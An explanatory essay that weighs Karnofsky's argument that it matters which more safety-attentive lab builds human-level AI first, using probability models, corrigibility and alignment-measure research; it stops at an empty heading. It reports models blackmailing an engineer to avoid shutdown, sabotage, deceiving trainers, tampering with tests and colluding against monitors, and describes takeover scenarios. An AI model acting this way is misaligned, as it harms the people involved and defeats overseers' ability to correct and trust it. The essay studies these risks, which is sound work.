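# Does it matter whether the lab more attentive to alignment builds human-level AI first?

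## The claim, its origin and its premises

One question in AI governance is whether it matters which company first builds human-level artificial intelligence. Suppose that Lab A and Lab B have similar staff and hardware, and that either could get there first, but Lab A puts more money, computing power and time into making its systems do what people intend. Which lab gets there first is worth caring about in itself if the world would be noticeably safer with Lab A first. If the world would be about equally safe either way, people who worry about AI can ignore the order and attend to other things, such as laws or the speed of the whole field.

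In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out several kinds of work that might lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the comments that year, a reply to other readers included a three-sentence argument that it could matter whether the lab more attentive to alignment builds human-level AI first. The argument uses several terms that people in the field seldom explain.

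### Labs, models and alignment

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

Training has two main stages. A model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. In pretraining, a program feeds the network text, has it predict each next word, compares the prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. Over trillions of words, the network learns much about language and the world, because text is hard to predict without such knowledge. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but poor at following instructions.

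Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people who compare two answers, from a second model that imitates those people's judgements, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend. Alignment is separate from skill, since a very able system can still pursue the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee alignment, because it scores behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that has learned to behave as intended except when it has a chance to gain a lot of resources unnoticed or unopposed. If no such chance comes up in training,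 this system scores the same as an aligned one.

Human-level AI means AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as skilled people, without being far beyond them. Karnofsky sensibly writes "human-level-ish", since such systems will be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. One reader told him that "human-level" and "safe" were close to contradictory, because humans are dangerous and a person locked in an AI lab could probably escape or talk the staff into a kind of parole. Karnofsky granted that human-level ability is not safe in itself. But he thought that straightforward efforts to catch, check and discourage bad behaviour could be quite effective on a system roughly as able as its supervisors, and might be much less effective on a far abler one. This is one reason the argument concerns the first human-level systems and not those that come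 long after. Another is that AI able to do AI research could help to align its own successors.

Everyone in this debate wants to avoid a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain control that people cannot take back. The usual reason for fearing one is instrumental convergence, the thesis that a capable system might seek money, computing power and protection from shutdown whatever its goals, because these are useful for almost any goal. People disagree about how strong this tendency is, and that disagreement set off the exchange from which Karnofsky's argument comes.

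### The exchange of 2023

Noosphere89, a regular contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected there to the idea that it makes little difference which company takes the lead. The commenter wrote that there were "fairly massive differences" between a world in which OpenAI or Anthropic won and one in which DeepMind did.

The reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic built language models, which on this account take only a few steps from input to output. A system gains little from picking up intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, when a task has so few steps. DeepMind relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system acts over many steps towards a distant reward and intermediate goals are more useful. So the companies that built language models would get systems with little or no drive towards power, and aligning them would be an ordinary engineering problem, with no need to guard against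 a system working against its makers. In a separate post that June, Noosphere89 therefore proposed helping OpenAI and Anthropic to beat DeepMind.

Another participant suspected that the claim tacitly assumed the winner would already have solved alignment, and also asked why anyone should think the companies were so different.

In replying to this question, Karnofsky did not treat "solved" as binary. He wrote that a number of measures could improve the odds that early human-level systems come out aligned "enough", even if alignment science brings no pleasant surprises. If one lab is more attentive to alignment than another, and more inclined to invest heavily in even basic measures, "it could matter which lab develops very capable AI systems first".

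Noosphere89 stuck to the technical point, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed. Barak agreed that an AI with goals differs from one that is not an agent at all, but thought the difference depended less on the lab than on the underlying technology, since DeepMind had also trained Chinchilla, a language model of the supposedly safe kind. Noosphere89 conceded that the technology makes the difference, but maintained that particular companies favour particular technologies, and added that the path OpenAI and Anthropic were on would probably not lead to human-level AI.

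The basis for Noosphere89's position has since disappeared. It was already weak in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were using reinforcement learning from human ratings to turn pretrained models into assistants. Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, every leading lab has come to use reinforcement learning heavily to train models to reason at length before they answer and to carry out long tasks as agents. This many-step training was supposed to set DeepMind apart, so if it does produce a drive towards power, it does so at Anthropic and OpenAI too.

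Karnofsky's argument concerns how much care a lab takes with whatever method it uses, so it does not depend on the contrast and can still hold if the method changes. But care is harder to observe than method. Outsiders can often find out roughly how a company trains its models, but they have a much harder time telling how it will behave when care requires sacrifices.

### Karnofsky's two phases, and his interests

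The essay above the reply helps explain it. Karnofsky preferred the word "playbook" to "plan" because "plan" suggests that failure is certain unless several unlikely things all go right. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the small communities working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. On that view, each useful piece of work improves the odds, even if other work goes badly.

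He divided the road to success into two phases. In the first, which he calls the initial alignment problem, somebody has to build safe, powerful AI systems that are roughly human-level. He said he was very uncertain how hard this would be. Alignment at that level might turn out to be trivial, or it might be "fiendishly hard".

The deployment problem arises once people know how to build safe human-level systems, because nothing compels everyone to do so and someone may still deploy a dangerous one. Karnofsky hoped that "safe actors" would band together until they outnumbered the unsafe ones and could slow or stop them. They would do this through common standards and monitoring, research that makes caution easier, and demonstrations of danger that persuade careless developers to take more care. Aligned human-level AI could help with all of this, so a small lead for the cautious side might grow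 into a large one. Meanwhile, the safe actors would have to keep their own systems aligned as those systems went beyond human level.

In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky explains that he chose "safe actors" over "cautious actors" because some developers might be safe mostly by luck or because alignment turned out to take little effort. A careless lab can therefore end up with an aligned system. The argument requires only that careless labs do so less often than careful ones.

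Karnofsky disclosed in the essay that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He acknowledged that this might affect his views, but he warned against inferring his opinions of particular labs from it and noted that he rarely shares such opinions in public. He had joined Anthropic himself by July 2025, when 80,000 Hours recorded the podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

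Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually careful about safety, so it stands to gain if people believe that the careful lab should be first. The three sentences from 2023 don't name a careful lab, and their logic doesn't depend on who wrote them. Still, Karnofsky's word should carry little weight on whether labs really differ and whether anyone should help one of them, because those are the two questions where his interests are strongest.

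### The argument in standard form

Written out with its unstated parts, the argument has four premises.

1. Degrees: alignment is not all or nothing. An early human-level system can be aligned enough, meaning safe enough for useful work, although nobody has proved it safe.
2. Measures: basic measures, the steps a lab could take with methods it already knows, raise the chance that its system is aligned enough.
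3. Difference: labs differ in how readily they take those steps, and they still differ when human-level AI is close.
4. Influence: what the first lab builds, and what it then does, affects whether a misaligned takeover happens.

It follows that which lab builds human-level AI first could matter.

Karnofsky asserted the premises about degrees and measures outright. His reply includes the premise about difference only in an "if" clause. It omits the premise about influence, which a reader has to infer from the two phases, where a safe first system and a modest lead help the cautious side to prevail.

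A little algebra shows how the premises work together. Let *a* be the chance that the first human-level systems are aligned enough if Lab A builds them, and *b* the same chance for Lab B. Let *g* be the chance that the world avoids a misaligned takeover when the first systems are aligned enough, and *h* the chance that it does so when they are not. If Lab A is first, the world avoids takeover with probability *ag* + (1 − *a*)*h*. For Lab B the figure is *bg* + (1 − *b*)*h*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

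(*a* − *b*) × (*g* − *h*).

Degrees, measures and difference make the left-hand bracket positive, and influence makes the right-hand bracket positive. The two brackets are multiplied, so the order of finish doesn't matter if either is zero, and matters very little if both are small. With invented figures of 70% against 60% for the labs and 90% against 50% for the world, Lab A finishing first improves the odds by 0.1 × 0.4, or four percentage points. That would be a lot when human control of the future is at stake. Yet if Lab B were going to finish first, a regulation that brought it up to Lab A's standard would add the same four points without changing the order.

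The formula treats *g* and *h* as the same for both labs. But a careful lab might also behave better after it has its system, for instance by slowing down at a warning sign or sharing its methods with rivals, which would make the gap between the labs wider than the formula gives. The gap could also be narrower, if a lab sure of its own virtue took risks that a more nervous one would avoid.

The conclusion that it "could matter" is modest, because it doesn't specify how large the effect is or imply that any existing lab is careful enough. A person can accept it and still think that all the labs should stop, or oppose helping the careful lab win because the help might speed up every lab or go to the wrong company. Karnofsky separately proposed supporting a "successful, careful AI lab", but called this the trickiest item on his list and the one with the most potential for harm. He had warned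 elsewhere that people overemphasize who develops advanced AI relative to how cautiously the world develops it.

Each premise has opponents, and Karnofsky's essay lists several of their objections among the reasons people give for expecting alignment to be very hard. One objection to the Degrees premise is that AI will pass human level so quickly that nobody will get to use a roughly aligned human-level system before facing a much more powerful one. Karnofsky found this plausible but had seen no reason to put its probability above 50%.

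The claim assumes that a more attentive lab could take measures that make its AI more likely to be aligned. Some people reject this premise because they think human-level ability tends to bring ambitious, unintended aims with it, so that no lab could succeed with known methods. Optimists who expect alignment to take almost no effort also reject it, because basic steps would then add nothing.

The premise that some labs are more attentive to alignment than others has critics inside the labs. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic over its race with OpenAI, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Neither company is acting responsibly". One company could still be less responsible than the other, but that distinction doesn't matter to a critic who thinks the race drives them all to the same conduct.

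Influence is disputed by people who expect rivals to catch up within months, or governments to take the decisions out of the labs' hands. It also fails if attack is so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. Karnofsky took that possibility seriously but did not think it the right default. People who doubt that misaligned systems would seek power also reject Influence, because they expect no takeover whichever lab is first.

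## What it means for alignment to be solved in degrees

Karnofsky's argument starts from the remark that whether alignment is "solved" is not binary. This could mean at least three things, and only one of them has to be true for it to matter which lab builds human-level AI first.

The claim that alignment can be solved in degrees could be about probability. Before a lab trains a system, nobody knows for certain whether it will be aligned, but the lab's choices can make that more or less likely. If two labs could each run their whole training process 100 times, Lab A might produce an aligned system in 70 runs and Lab B in 60.

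Saying that alignment is solved in degrees could also be a claim about how closely a system's goals match what its developers intended. A system might share all of its developers' aims, or it might share most of them and be indifferent to a few things they care about.

Saying that alignment is partly solved could also mean that a system behaves well only in some situations and up to some level of capability. It may be dependable when it writes software but not when it manages money, or it may behave well only until it is capable enough to tell when nobody is checking.

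The argument about the labs holds even if alignment doesn't come in degrees. A common reason for denying that it does is that a very capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, so a small error in its aims could end in a very bad world. But *a* and *b* in the earlier formula are chances, and even if every system is either safe or lethal, the chance of getting a safe one can depend on which lab builds it.

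### What counts as aligned enough

Fit and reach still matter because they define which outcome the chance refers to. The highest bar is a system that people could safely give unlimited power forever, with no opportunity to correct it later. Its makers would have to get its goals right in every respect and foresee every way it might change.

A much lower standard is that the system takes no part in a takeover and that people can get much of the benefit of its abilities, including help with aligning the next system. A system could meet this standard even if its values differed noticeably from its makers', as long as it did the work they gave it and let them correct it or shut it down. Nobody would have to show that the same methods work on machines at every level of intelligence.

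Karnofsky's "enough" is close to the lower bar. One reader of his essay argued that training a system to be honest would remove its ability to deceive and some of the understanding that makes it human-level. Karnofsky thought training was more likely to instil something like a habit of honesty. The habit might sometimes fail, but he did not think training had to eliminate deception, especially if other checks on the system worked well.

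How well aligned a system needs to be also depends on its situation. A system with no realistic route to power can have fairly bad goals and still do useful work. If the same system ran its company's servers, its goals would have to be much better. The required level of alignment depends on what the system could gain by behaving well, how likely people are to catch it if it misbehaves, and whether anything else could stop it. A lab can therefore improve the system's goals, change the opportunities it has, or do both.

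More alignment is not always safer, however. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes how partial success can lead into a "dangerous valley". A developer has no reason to release a system that constantly misbehaves, because it is useless. After some alignment work, the system may be good enough to sell but still too dangerous for its release to benefit society. The developer may release it anyway, because other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

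In principle, this could make the world safer if Lab B is first. In the earlier formula, the world had the same chance, *h*, of avoiding takeover after a failure at either lab. But Lab A's failures might be subtler and more likely to reach the market, so that this chance is, say, 30% after a failure at Lab A and 50% after one at Lab B. If the other invented figures stay the same (a 70% chance of success at Lab A, 60% at Lab B, and a 90% chance of avoiding takeover after a success), the world's overall chance of avoiding takeover is 72% if Lab A is first and 74% if Lab B is.

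A drop that large seems unlikely if Lab A is also careful about what it releases, since holding back a profitable system it has doubts about is one of the main ways a lab can sacrifice profit for safety. It is more likely with a lab that only takes care to make its products pleasant to use.

### The logistic success curve

How much a lab's care improves the chance of success depends on how hard alignment is. People in the field often describe this with a "logistic success curve". The phrase comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI.

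In the dialogue, an investor asks a security expert to help a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods. The head of the company sees little need to worry about people cheating the drones. The investor pleads that moving from a 0% to a 10% chance of a secure product would be worth a great deal. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds and does not add percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times likelier brings them to 200,000 to 1, which is still no chance worth speaking of. With a project whose chance is 15% to begin with, it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or even 80%. (Multiplying its odds by five would give 47%.)

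The curve has a simple formula. Let *c* stand for a lab's care and *d* for the difficulty of alignment, measured on the same scale. The chance that the lab's system is aligned enough is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*c* − *d*)),

where *e* is the constant 2.718. When care equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Each further unit of care multiplies the odds of success by *e*. Plotted against care, the chance runs nearly flat along the bottom, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out again near 100%.

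As an illustration, with invented numbers, give Lab A a care of 2 and Lab B a care of 0.

| Difficulty | Lab A succeeds | Lab B succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*d* = −4) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
| Middling (*d* = 1) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Hard (*d* = 8) | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.2 points |

Lab A's odds of success are 7.4 times Lab B's in every row. In the hard case, Lab A is about seven times as likely to succeed, but this hardly matters because both labs almost certainly fail. In the easy case, both almost certainly succeed. The same difference in care adds much to the chance of success only at middling difficulty.

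Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Someone who thinks the three are equally likely should expect Lab A to do better by about 16 points on average. The choice of those three points matters little, since the average gap is 16.5 points if every difficulty from −4 to 8 is equally likely. Under the earlier invented figures for the world (a 90% chance of avoiding takeover after a success and 50% after a failure), a 16-point gap between the labs lowers the risk of takeover by a little over six points. A wider spread of beliefs would shrink the effect further but not eliminate it.

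Uncertainty about how hard alignment is doesn't by itself make the order of the labs matter. Consider someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and gives no weight to the middle. That person also gives the first lab a roughly even chance of success, but the two labs' chances now differ by less than one percentage point. So a person's overall estimate of the risk reveals little about whether the order should matter to them. That depends on how much of their uncertainty falls on the steep part of the curve.

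People disagree widely about how hard alignment is. Some think that advanced intelligence brings good goals with it, in which case every lab would solve alignment. Others accept that a misaligned system is possible but expect customers to refuse dangerous products, or expect the ordinary concern of staff, the public and regulators to be enough. On those views Lab B would also come close to solving it, because pressure from these groups would make it more careful whether or not its managers are interested in alignment. At the other extreme, some people think that no realistic amount of care at either lab would be enough and that only a radical curb on AI development would help. Many safety researchers take a position in between, working on the assumption that alignment needs special effort but can be solved with it. The order in which the labs build human-level AI matters most if these researchers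 are right.

Karnofsky thought humanity had a real chance of success, meaning more than about 10%, even if the alignment field hardly grew. He expected safety measures to be fallible and even the best labs to employ some reckless people. But he compared this to sleeping under a bed net full of holes, which may still help, and whose owner may avoid malaria. His main reason was that he found no argument for failure convincing, and he put the burden of proof on the pessimists.

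A 10% chance of success could come entirely from worlds in which alignment is easy, and then extra care would add almost nothing. To conclude that every improvement helps, Karnofsky also needs to give some probability to worlds of intermediate difficulty, where extra care could change the outcome. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* suggests that aligning the first human-level systems might be fairly easy, and that a small amount of progress might then make the crucial difference. This is Karnofsky's judgement about how hard alignment is, and he doesn't derive it from anything firmer.

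The formula also makes care look more like a budget than it is. The expert in MIRI's dialogue denies that a company can add security to a finished product, or get it by hiring an adviser with little authority. For a truly new kind of system, the expert says, at least one founder must have a rare talent for imagining how things go wrong, and the founders who lack it must trust that person. If alignment is like this, a lab could double its spending on safety and barely raise its chance of success, and two labs with very different budgets might have nearly the same chance. Karnofsky's argument works only if basic measures help more than this, which experiments would have to test.

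### When care has something to work on

A lab's care helps largely by finding and correcting failures, so even if alignment is only moderately difficult, the lab has to be able to see them. Karnofsky's *Playbook* describes a system that researchers might one day encounter, which misbehaves at first, improves as its trainers correct it, and comes to seem extremely well behaved. Researchers then look inside and find that it is examining each situation for an opportunity to misbehave secretly or decisively. Training would have taught such a system to behave well only when it had no such opportunity. A lab that watched only its outward behaviour could run twice as many tests and become more confident without being any safer.

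People also have to be around after the failures to learn from them. If small incidents come well before large ones, a careful lab can study them and change its methods, while a careless lab may ignore them. This difference between the labs disappears if the first serious failure is a successful AI takeover.

Both kinds of feedback are easier to get from systems that are not far beyond the people overseeing them. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Ryan Greenblatt advises labs on the handoff, the point at which people let AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors. He recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably not qualitatively more capable than the best human experts. Such systems are easier to check on any given task,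 less likely to be secretly working against people, and less able to take over if they are. Little speed would be lost, since he thinks they might run more than 30 times as fast as humans.

It is doubtful that labs will be using roughly human-level systems for long. Once AI can do AI research, it can improve the hardware and software it runs on. Karnofsky says the gains might mostly increase the number of roughly human-level systems, or they might mostly make each system more capable. Alignment would be harder in the second case, because overseers would soon be dealing with systems much more capable than they are. In a footnote, he says this more dangerous case seems likelier to him, though it is hard to judge. That possibility counts against his argument, because it would shorten the period in which ordinary care works best.

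It also limits what success with current models can prove. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that parts of alignment were proving easier than feared. The researcher David Dalrymple had found current models better aligned than he anticipated, although his range for existential risk still started at 5%. But the article held that the hardest problem remained untouched, because researchers were still working "on easy mode" with models that were not really superhuman. Good results so far are some evidence against extreme difficulty at human level, but weaker evidence about systems beyond that level.

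### Errors across generations

An aligned human-level system would soon help build a more capable successor, which would help build another. Suppose each new generation has a 95% chance of being aligned if the one before it was. The chance that ten new generations in a row are aligned is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 99% chance per generation, it is about 90%. Over a hundred generations, the chance falls to about 37% at 99% per generation and to less than 1% at 95%.

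The effect of compounding on the comparison between labs depends on who builds the later generations. If Lab A has a 99% chance of aligning each generation and Lab B has a 95% chance, and whichever comes first builds every successor, a gap of four percentage points in one generation grows to about 30 over ten. Compounding makes care more important in that case, at least until there are so many generations that both labs fail. But if the first lab's care affects only the first system, and every later generation has a 95% chance whoever was first, alignment lasts through ten more generations only 60% of the time. The advantage of having Lab A first then shrinks from four percentage points to 2.4.

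Multiplying the chances of success assumes that each generation's outcome is independent of the others, so the result may be too low or too high. If one method works on all the generations or on none, ten generations are hardly riskier than one. If later systems are harder to check, the chance of success may fall with each generation. More hopefully, an aligned system may notice and repair errors in its successors.

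*Corrigibility* (2017), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the usual source for this idea. Christiano calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix any mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control of it. In general, an agent will prefer to build agents that share its preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what people wanted, the distortion passes to the next generation, and copying errors may make it worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it can know that the overseer would want its understanding improved.

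Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", a region from which systems tend to move towards better alignment. He compares the usual picture of AI development to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and a series of corrigible systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sloping sides turn small missteps back towards the middle.

A second made-up calculation shows how much this could change. Each generation passes on *k* times the error in its goals and adds one unit of new error. If *k* is 1, nothing gets repaired, and ten generations accumulate ten units. If *k* is one half, the total never exceeds two units. If *k* is 1.2, each generation amplifies the error it inherits, and the total reaches 26 units after ten generations. A basin exists only where *k* is below 1 and the errors are small enough that the system's goals still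 favor repairing them.

Christiano expected it to be broad because an AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people want the off button to work or that they object to being lied to. A more capable system should predict this better. He contrasted such a system with one that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals. If its goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the second system has a reason to resist.

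Christiano also admitted that the argument was simplified and "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind could still make it lose its corrigibility, and corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour may. Yudkowsky had raised a related danger: a system that seems corrigible while it is less capable than humans might reconsider the same principle once it is more intelligent and arrive at extreme behaviour. Christiano answered that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it re-examines. They were disagreeing about the inner workings of systems that did not yet exist.

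It also matters what goal a system's corrections move towards. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai asks whether the same reasoning extends from corrigibility to human values. One difficulty is that a system with a slightly misdefined goal of human flourishing may be very good at correcting its successors, but will correct them towards that misdefined goal. Overseers can fix this only if the system also gives weight to their objections.

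Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what went wrong and devise a fix. This work requires corrigibility, because a system that is not corrigible usually has reasons to interfere. But a system's willingness to be corrected doesn't guarantee that anyone will find or understand the fault. A spacecraft that accepts new software by radio is correctable in the same sense, but it stops being correctable if someone uploads a program that disables the radio. The basin metaphor is therefore misleading if it suggests that good intentions are enough to correct a system.

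In Greenblatt's version, set out in an essay for Redwood Research, a system is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are more so. It needs sound judgement on confusing questions whose answers people can't check, and it has to work fast enough to keep up with outside dangers, such as less careful AI projects. Staying in the basin might take negligible extra work, or ten times the work of making the systems more capable. Humans could fill some gaps at first, for instance by making the strategic decisions, until the systems became too fast for them.

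Greenblatt guesses that, given a good start, the systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over outside dangers. He puts a question mark after the figure, and for most of the essay he assumes that developers have separately dealt with systems that scheme against them. The figure estimates *g* in the earlier formula, the world's chance after the first system comes out well. It is not evidence that either lab will get that far.

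If there is such a basin, small differences in how well systems are aligned at the start may decide whether they end up aligned at all, since systems inside it improve and systems outside it drift away. This fits Karnofsky's argument, which requires only a difference in the chance of starting inside. But a very wide basin would include both labs' systems, and a very narrow one might exclude both. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, and finds it more plausible that it will be very hard to reach than that there is none.

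## What basic alignment measures achieve

A lab's willingness to spend time and money on alignment helps only if there are useful steps it can take. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, lists some for an imagined company called Magma, which expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to prepare before a rival is likely to deploy something similar. In that time it can score its model's behaviour more accurately, train the model on situations designed to tempt it, close security holes, have AI systems check one another, and test whether these measures work.

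Karnofsky thought these steps would "significantly improve" Magma's odds of success. He also thought Magma might benefit from continuing them well past the point where they help to make a useful product. A lab's attitude to alignment matters beyond that point, because a company needs no special interest in alignment to do what its customers will pay for.

### A lab that takes no special precautions

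Karnofsky was building on *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), in which his colleague Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen without such steps. She argued that misaligned AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions held. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can. The second is that reinforcement learning from human feedback, applied to larger models and more kinds of task, eventually produces systems that can do science on their own. The third is that companies make only a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday behaviour but taking only obvious steps against a takeover. Cotra assumed that companies would race and be naive, without claiming that they would, to see how large the danger was before anyone tried to reduce it.

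She argues that the people who score the model's behaviour make mistakes, so a misleading answer will sometimes earn a higher score than an honest one. A model that understands how its trainers score it can work out when this will happen. Training therefore favours a model that behaves well when its trainers can check and deceives them when that scores higher. In the lab this does limited damage. Once many copies of the model are changing the world faster than people can follow, seizing control may serve its goals better than continuing to please people. Penalising an early attempt may only teach the model to wait for a better opportunity.

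Cotra's naive lab does plenty of safety work. It trains its models not to make prejudiced remarks, encourage self-harm or delete a customer's code, because nobody would want a product that did. Cotra thought ordinary methods could probably solve these problems. Karnofsky's measures go further, although a lab could take most of them using methods it already knows. To support the premise that basic measures help, experiments have to show that Karnofsky's measures achieve something everyday safety work does not.

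### How the measures are meant to work

Accurate reinforcement means scoring a model on what it did rather than what it seemed to do. Suppose a model writes a program that tampers with the tests so that it appears to work better than it does. If the supervisor misses this, training makes tampering more likely. Magma could break the program into pieces small enough for a person to judge, ask one AI system to argue that the program is sound and another that it isn't, or spend much longer on each judgement. It could also penalise most heavily the misbehaviour it is least likely to catch. If supervisors notice a kind of cheating only one time in 20, that cheating is rewarded on average unless the penalty is at least 19 times the reward. All these measures take staff time and computing power. Even a model that always received the right score could behave unexpectedly in a situation that training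 never covered.

Adversarial training is meant to deal with unfamiliar situations. People or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave, and trainers penalise the misbehaviour. Karnofsky gives the example of a lab that trains away the worst 1% of a model's behaviour, then the worst 1% of what it can still find, and so on for five rounds. By the last round, the lab is correcting behaviour that would occur about once in ten billion cases of ordinary training (0.01^5). He did not conclude that the risk of catastrophe would be that small, because a deployed system will meet opportunities to misbehave that were not included in training. A model trained on many fake opportunities may treat a real one as probably fake, or it may learn to tell the two apart. A lab can always search for stranger inputs, so two labs that both use adversarial training may do very different amounts of it.

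AI systems can also look for faults in one another's work. They are faster and cheaper than people, and because they reason in ways similar to the systems they check, they may notice deceptions that people would miss. But people still have to decide who is right when two systems disagree, and the systems might cooperate against their supervisors. Karnofsky suggested using systems that differ in size, training and information to make this harder. Imperfect checks can still help, since even a small rise in the chance of detection can make deception much less worthwhile. He thought a great deal depended on how well such checks would work and how much effort a lab put into them.

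Magma can test whether its other measures have worked. For example, it might pick some apparently safe code at random and examine it with 100 times the usual effort. If the audit finds deception, Karnofsky thinks Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, not merely penalise the model. He also suggests keeping some tests out of training. If researchers learn to read signs of dishonesty inside a model, for example, training the model not to show those signs might teach it to hide them. The signs stay informative for longer if the lab uses them only for testing.

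Karnofsky expected these measures to make little difference if models seldom learn to deceive their trainers, or if they become far more capable than their supervisors. He guessed that the truth lay between these extremes, and he had little sympathy for estimates of the chance of a takeover in Magma's world that were below 10% or above 90%.

### Teaching a model reasons

In 2022, views about what basic alignment measures achieve were almost entirely speculation. Since then, labs have built models capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, and have tried to correct that misbehavior.

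In 2025 Anthropic published tests that place a model in a fictional dilemma. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behavior mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools.

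The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 small amounts of extra training and tested how often it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The tests became public after the model had finished pretraining, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them. The table shows the average rate across the three tests and the amount of training text in tokens (words or parts of words).

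| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers generated dilemmas much like the tests, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. This was the obvious remedy, but it reduced misbehavior the least. The rate of misbehavior fell much further when they prompted the model to discuss its values as it wrote the responses, then removed the prompt before training. They also trained it on conversations in which it advised a user facing a dilemma. This data had a 28th as much text as the largest set of test-like data and worked as well, even though the AI never faced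 the dilemma itself.

A rate of 22% means that a single model misbehaved in 22% of its test runs, and nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of takeover, such as *a* or *b* in the earlier formula. The result also matters less if training removed only the habit that the tests measured, which a comparison of released models suggests can happen. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Among the experimental models, those trained on the advice data also did better on a broader assessment than those trained on the test-like data.

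Three million tokens are about a millionth of the text a lab uses in pretraining, so training on them costs almost nothing. Finding the right tokens is harder. To produce the advice data, a model drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. A lab that copied the general idea but skipped this step would have gained very little, so careful experimenting mattered more here than the size of the budget.

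Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, before the usual training in conversation. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments such improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. In a related experiment in May 2026, Anthropic taught a model its specification, a description of its intended behaviour, before training it on examples. This worked better than training on examples alone at every number of examples tried, from 1,250 to 80,000.

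OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues had found that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI could push its behaviour in the same direction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested those documents on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved well, another on 230,000 in which they behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour still scored best and the one trained on bad behaviour worst, but all three had about the same average scores when they worked as agents. Some of the agent tests came from a 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and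 look for covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, far more than Anthropic's advice data, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Its documents described AI systems choosing well or badly in fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's described a particular character and its principles. OpenAI also did no safety training afterwards, to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. The documents may work mainly by helping later safety training to generalise.

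Reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports that OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, which improved their results on dozens of tests. The gains extended to subjects not used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them.

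### Cheating in training

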